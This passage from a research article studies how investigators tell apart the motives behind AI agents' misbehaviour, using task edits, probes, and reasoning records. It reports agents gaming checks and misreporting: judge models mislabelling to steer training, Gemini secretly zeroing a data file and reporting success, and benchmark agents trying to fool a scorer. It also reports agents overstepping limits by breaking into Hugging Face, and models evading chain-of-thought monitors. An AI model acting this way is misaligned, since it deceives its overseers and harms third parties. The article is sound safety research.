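- The behaviour has several plausible causes.
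- It is not an obvious result of the model's training.
- The user's wishes are clear.
- Nothing in the environment suggests the bad action or supplies an excuse for it.
- The situation could occur in real life.

They found these hard to combine because current models rarely misbehave in the ways that interest them unless the setup is somewhat contrived. They consider cheating on realistic coding tasks a promising exception.

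### An ambiguous edit to the migration task

Suppose the database company reruns the migration many times from the beginning, and the agent skips the comparison in about 80% of runs, far more often than a merely careless agent would. The remaining explanations are that the agent has the rival goal or that, as considered earlier, it falsely believes the completion check already compares the contents of every record. If an agent with the intended goal has a 10% chance of holding this belief, the probability of the rival goal is now 9.6%.

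The company then adds a sentence to the instructions saying that the check only counts rows, and runs the migration many more times. If the false belief caused the skipping, the agent should now skip about 10% of comparisons. If the agent has the rival goal, it should keep skipping 80%. However, an agent with the rival goal might start making the comparisons because it takes the new sentence as a warning that somebody will inspect the copy. The table also includes a 10% chance that the sentence fails to correct the false belief.

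| Chance that an agent with the rival goal takes the sentence as a warning | Rival's probability if skipping falls to 10% | Rival's probability if skipping stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 52% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 46% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 35% |

If this side effect has a 20% chance of occurring, the probability of the rival explanation stays slightly above the 2% threshold for a pause, even if the skipping nearly stops. More runs with the same sentence would add little evidence, as with repeated probes. A different edit could have the same chances of going wrong, but for unrelated reasons. If the skipping also fell after that edit, the probability of the rival explanation would be about 0.5%.

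### Agreement instead of a known answer

Nobody knows for certain why a language model took an action, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments. The experiments need different weaknesses, or they may all be wrong for the same reason.

One of Singh and Kroiz's cases shows how several tests can correct a simple explanation. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. During the task, it read company files showing that the main client used the product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but in none of the runs where the researchers replaced the surveillance material with harmless material.

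Removing the ethically troubling content while leaving other problems in place reduced the warnings to 35%. No other single edit had nearly as large an effect, which suggests that ethical concern was the main motive. The researchers then changed the email's recipient but not its content.

| Recipient | Runs in which the model disclosed the surveillance |
|---|---|
| Company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
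| Company considering a takeover | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Licensing regulator | 23% |
| Landlords | 11% |

A model concerned only about the minority's plight would have had at least as much reason to tell a reporter or a regulator as to tell an investor. The model also seems to have been trying to protect people who were about to make a financial decision. Neither experiment alone would have revealed both motives.

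Testing one factor at a time can also miss a cause when stronger ones hide its effect. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden at first reduced the share of runs containing a warning only slightly, from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several of the model's other reasons to disclose, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue that many studies of deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour in AI draw stronger conclusions than their experiments support. Many lack the controls to tell whether a behaviour comes from a genuine goal or from an ambiguous instruction, role-play or a trained habit of finishing tasks. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to match their evidence to the kind of claim they make. Showing how a model behaves takes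 less evidence than showing what mechanism inside it causes the behaviour. By this standard, rerunning a task after editing a sentence in the prompt can show that the sentence affects what the model does, but not what mechanism inside the model produces the effect.

Gupta and colleagues also show that a measured rate can depend on the judge. When language models scored the same set of model answers under different settings, the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Singh and Kroiz used a language model to decide whether each email contained a warning, so their exact percentages may also depend on the judge. Comparing two versions of a task is more reliable than relying on the exact percentages, as long as the judge scores both versions the same way.

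### Reversing the consequence of a label

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies published by Anthropic, describes a particularly clean task edit. The researchers asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied with an operator's instruction in each of 18 transcripts. Claude had refused each time on ethical grounds, for example because following the instruction would have helped a government spy on its citizens, so the right answer was always "non-compliant".

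The prompt also described how developers would use the judge's answer. In the standard version, they would train future models to avoid whatever the judge labelled non-compliant, and in the reversed version, whatever it labelled compliant. A judge that wanted future models to keep refusing such requests would have a reason to lie only in the standard version, whereas one that had misunderstood the question should make the same mistake in both.

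| Judge | Wrong labels, standard version | Wrong labels, reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Each figure comes from 90 answers. Since the transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, the difference is strong evidence that the consequence influenced the answers. The consequence does not explain every error, because Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time when the prompt didn't mention one. In such cases, the model often reasoned that an ethical refusal was compliance with a higher rule. A stricter definition of compliance reduced its error rate in the standard version from 85.6% to 6.7%, although the model often declined to give a label instead.

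Lynch and colleagues then kept the original definition but gave the judges an explicit option to decline. Most Claude judges usually declined, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of its answers. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the Claude judges' error rates fell to at most 3.3%. Having to choose a label cannot explain the errors that remained in the standard version, because the judges could have declined.

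Technical settings can distort even a well-controlled comparison. Opus 4.8's error rate in the standard version first appeared to be 50.0% because some of its reasoning hit the length limit before it gave an answer. With a higher limit, the rate rose to 74.4%. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but this is not a fair ranking because Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about.

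### When the model recognises a test

Singh and Kroiz distinguish *evaluation awareness*, where a model infers what a test is for and adjusts its behaviour, from *simulation awareness*, where it notices only that the situation seems artificial. Simulation awareness is less of a problem, because a model that has not inferred what the testers are measuring has no clear way to game the result.

In the investor email task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned in fewer than 10% of runs that it might be in a test. Those runs had nearly the same rate of warnings as the others, and the researchers excluded them from their analysis. This is reassuring only if the model writes down its suspicions whenever it has them. It may recognise the test in every run but mention it in only a few, which would also make the warning rates similar.

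Lindner and colleagues found that some Gemini models behaved worse when they suspected a test. These models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action, and took that action on purpose. Another investigation found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats such scenarios as puzzles that call for an unconventional solution, or as simulations without real consequences. Bad behaviour in a test may therefore be weak evidence of what a model would do if the harm were real.

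One of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios shows how hard it can be to determine a model's motives. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project whose leader had overruled its objections to an experiment on another model. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly sabotaged the experiment, for example by replacing a crucial data file with zeros and then reporting success. It wrote that the scenario might be a test in 12 of the 20 runs, more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

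These rates of 58% and 50% are too close, and the groups too small, to show whether suspicion made sabotage more likely. The scenario also came from a search for failures and was tried out mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The results show that the sabotage can recur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

### Changes partway through a run

In most of these experiments, investigators edit the task and rerun the agent from the beginning. The edit may change the agent's early steps, and the agent may then never reach the situation the investigators wanted to study. Restarting from a saved point in the run avoids this and also shows how much the beginning of a run determines its end.

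Singh and Kroiz tried this with a guessing game. A model has to find a secret number with a limited number of guesses, and a program reports whether each guess is too high or too low. The program is wrong 30% of the time, but its source code reveals which file contains the answer. Kimi K2.5 cheated by reading the file in 6 of 99 runs.

The researchers took one of those six runs, kept only the first paragraph of the model's reasoning, and let the model continue from there 29 times. It cheated in 25 of those continuations. The paragraph sets out the problem and its rules and never mentions cheating, so someone who read only that far would have no obvious reason for concern. This result comes from a single opening paragraph, but the opening also affected how often the older Kimi K2 Thinking cheated. It did so in 65% of runs from one opening paragraph and in 38% from another.

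The same technique could help investigators find the step that led to a bad action in a long run. They could restart the agent several times from the halfway point. If it still usually takes the bad action, the cause probably lies in the first half. Otherwise, it probably lies in the second. If a single step in a run of 64 was responsible, six rounds of halving would find it. The search may fail if several steps contributed.

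Restarting from the middle does not by itself change the agent's situation, but one experiment did introduce something new during the run. Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve another model's instructions so that the other model would solve maths problems better, and it often cheated by writing the answers to the practice problems into the instructions. It stopped cheating when the software made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes this as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But a model that had been cheating deliberately might also stop if it were repeatedly asked about it.

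Lynch and colleagues used simulated users who could make new requests during a run. In one scenario, a founder who is closing his company has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide this from his investors. GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading notice, wrote a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a company file. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment.

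The refusal shows that the model would not do whatever the founder asked, though an observer who had seen only the first three requests might have concluded that it would. The refusal does not establish a fixed limit, because in another run of the same scenario GPT-5.5 refused even to send the notice.

A direct question can also reveal something that the agent's actions have not. In one of the runs where Gemini sabotaged the experiment, its summary left out the replaced file. The project leader then asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had omitted any changes. Gemini admitted what it had done, so in that run it was willing to hide the sabotage by omission but did not lie about it when asked.

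## Judging a motive from the record of a finished run

Rerunning a task with edits requires access to the model and a close copy of its situation. After a real incident, investigators may have neither and have to work from the records of the run. If the recorded actions fit two goals, the agent's written reasoning may help distinguish between them. Its *activations*, the numbers a language model computes internally as it produces each word, may also help.

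For example, two database agents may both skip the comparison, one after writing that the completion check already compares every record, and the other after writing that only the row count matters. Each explanation is more likely under one goal than the other. However, a model's text may leave out the real reason for an action or give a reason that had no effect on it. Activations are part of the computation that produces the action, but researchers first have to work out what they encode.

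### Reading a map from activations

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with an analysis of activations. They asked an agent, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from having no walls to being a maze. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

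The agent chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the moves could not distinguish this association from a second goal.

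They then trained *probes*, small programs that predict a known fact from a model's activations. For each square, the probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better of two designs was right about 70% of the time. It nearly always labelled the goal square correctly, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too.

A decoded map of the grid can help separate a different goal from a mistaken belief. If an agent walks away from the goal square, it may have a different goal, or it may have the square's position wrong. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the agent did. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so an imprecise map may explain many of the errors. This is only moderate evidence, because with four possible moves some matches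 will occur by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better overall, at about 87% compared with 82.5% for the decoded map.

The result also depends on when the investigator reads the activations. The map was 75% accurate just before the model began its written reasoning and 60% accurate just after. Over the same interval, a probe that predicted the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations recorded just before an action may therefore reveal more about the action and less about where the agent thinks its goal is.

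A probe can also find information that the model does not use. To check whether the agent used the maps, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing activations in single layers, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. They therefore leave open whether the maps cause the behaviour.

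The study also did not test whether a probe can detect a rival goal. The prompt stated the model's goal, and the probes had no category for keys, so they could not show why the agent went towards the keys. Training a probe for the database agent's rival goal would be difficult for the same reason that GRAIL is: there is a lack of runs by agents known to have that goal.

### Two motives for one intrusion

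In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a *flag*. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

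Early coverage, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said that the models wanted to steal the answers to the benchmark. They may instead have wanted to learn how the *scorer*, the program that marks their work, decides whether they have passed. An agent with either motive would have reason to break into Hugging Face and copy private datasets about the benchmark, so the intrusion does little to distinguish the two motives. Both also serve the further goal of passing.

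Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning about the scorer was the more important motive. The investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

The agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task within hours of setting up their message board, before the attack began. An agent that wanted only the flag could have submitted it and stopped. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a message warning the others that, according to the paper, the flag was "NECESSARY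 NOT SUFFICIENT".

This does not completely rule out theft as a motive. A full worked solution, unlike a bare flag, would have satisfied the check that the agents imagined, so they might have wanted to steal one. Wijk and colleagues rank solutions second because many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible. If those agents were right, there was no solution to steal. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

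| Evidence | Expected if the agents wanted answers | Expected if they wanted to learn about the scorer | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can compute the flag | Submit it, unless they also want a worked solution | Carry on, if they think the flag is not enough | They carried on for days |
| The task seems impossible | Little reason to look for a solution | Strong reason to look for a way to fool the scorer | Nearly all the tasks discussed were ones no model had solved |
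| Work before the attack | Mostly a search for solutions | Mostly attempts to make a false success look genuine | Solutions at first, then mostly attempts to fool the scorer |
| Records of other agents' runs | Worth copying for the solutions | Worth copying for clues about scoring | The agents looked for them, which fits both motives |
| Stated reasons for joining | Solutions | The scorer | Both, in most cases |

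The last row comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A language model read their transcripts and labelled every motive it found. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, so at least 86 received both labels. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to see other runs to learn how the scorer had marked them. If a quarter of the agents labelled "scorer" should have been labelled "solutions or other runs", the two main motives would be about equally common.

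The 100 agents had read the same messages, and one agent's idea about the scorer could spread to hundreds of others, so their stated motives are not independent evidence either. The fact that they could already compute the flags is therefore better evidence than the number of stated motives.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they had computed. An observer who knew this, and assumed the agents did too, would have seen no reason for them to study the scorer. The messages and reasoning were valuable mainly because they revealed this false belief, which makes the rest of the agents' behaviour much easier to explain.

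### Helping other agents, and knowing better

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others information. The model that labelled the transcripts found this apparent third motive, a wish to help the group, in 21 of the 100. But many of the agents taking these risks had little to lose, because they had already seen the computed flag and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. One wrote that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". Another planned a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work, because the danger to its own result outweighed the small benefit to the others.

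Clearer evidence of helpfulness is that agents freely shared information even when doing so did not help with their own task. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it trains its models to work together through an official tool, and suggests that this habit carried over to the message board.

The reasoning text also provides evidence about whether the agents attacked because they misunderstood their task. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside the scope of the task, and Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of it. If misalignment means knowingly going against the user's wishes, these agents were misaligned whatever their motive. A few refused to take part. Another agent stopped because the user had not asked it to attack Hugging Face, then continued when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.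 An investigator could therefore draw different conclusions about this agent depending on which part of its reasoning they read.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. It was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading, which may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately, and they did not have time to check the motive labels in detail.

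The sample of 100 may also be unrepresentative, because it covers agents that joined when the attack was already under way. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have started earlier, with an agent that was trying to get a restricted dataset of runs on a related benchmark because it might contain something useful, and that fits either motive.

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions. It did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest. Agents had altered small parts of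 about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use.

Perhaps most importantly, the investigators could not run the internal research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, so they could not test new agents by telling them truthfully that only the flag counted. If the original agents had studied the scorer in order to pass, the new agents should have submitted the flag and stopped. Any continued search for worked solutions would have needed another explanation.

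### OpenAI's account of the motive

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, and they differ in emphasis. Its technical report says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The shorter accompanying article also calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", but adds that most agents already had the correct flag. In many cases, it says, the agents were still working on the attack days after finding the flag because of their beliefs about the scorer.

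That passage supports Wijk and colleagues' conclusion better than it supports OpenAI's own summary. It is not fully independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew on their investigation and both groups studied many of the same records. Part of the disagreement may also be about words, since OpenAI uses "reward hacking" for any unintended way of earning a high score, which covers both stealing a solution and fooling a scorer.

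The motive matters for preventing another attack. Keeping the solutions out of reach would remove the reason to attack for an agent that was trying to steal them, but not for one that was trying to understand the scorer. An accurate description of the scoring might remove the second agent's reason, but here the agents would also have learned from it that they could cheat by submitting the computed flag. OpenAI says it is now training models to report impossible tasks or stop safely, which would address both motives if it works.

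### How far to trust written reasoning

Some evidence suggests that the agents' reasoning in the July attack was candid. They wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which would have exposed them at once if the scorer could read their reasoning. Text meant to impress the scorer would have left this out. OpenAI also found the agents "highly explicit" about trying to deceive. It estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

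The absence of a motive from the record is weaker evidence than a written statement of one. The investigators' scans found that agents very rarely wrote about hiding their actions from people, as opposed to from automated checks. The agents may seldom have tried to hide their actions from people. They may also have tried without writing about it, or written about it in words that the scans missed.

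Newer models may write down less. Several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in its *monitorability*. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses this term for the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

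The decrease appeared even when nobody had encouraged Astra to hide anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. The company found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A model can therefore behave better on average even as its text becomes a less reliable guide to the times it behaves badly.

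A related measure is how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. The news site Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This control removes one reason to assume that the text is candid, but it does not show that a model uses the control to deceive.

Astra may add to the problem because it reportedly uses a *looped* network. Such a network passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing each word, so it can do more of its work without writing anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) says that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Investigators would then depend more on activations, but the evidence about them so far comes from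 tasks as simple as finding a square on a grid.

The database example shows how a loss of monitorability affects the evidence. After the agent skips the comparison, the probability that it has the rival goal is 7.9%. Suppose the company then searches the agent's chain of thought for a statement that only the row count matters. An agent with the intended goal writes this in 1% of such runs, perhaps through careless wording. The table covers different rates at which an agent with the rival goal might write it.

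| Share of agents with the rival goal that write it | Rival's probability if the statement is there | Rival's probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 77% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 46% | 7.2% |

Even in the last row, the statement is strong evidence when it appears, but its absence soon stops being reassuring. With the earlier threshold of 2% for pausing the agent, a chain of thought without the statement would be enough for the company to let the agent continue only if at least 76% of agents with the rival goal would have made the statement.
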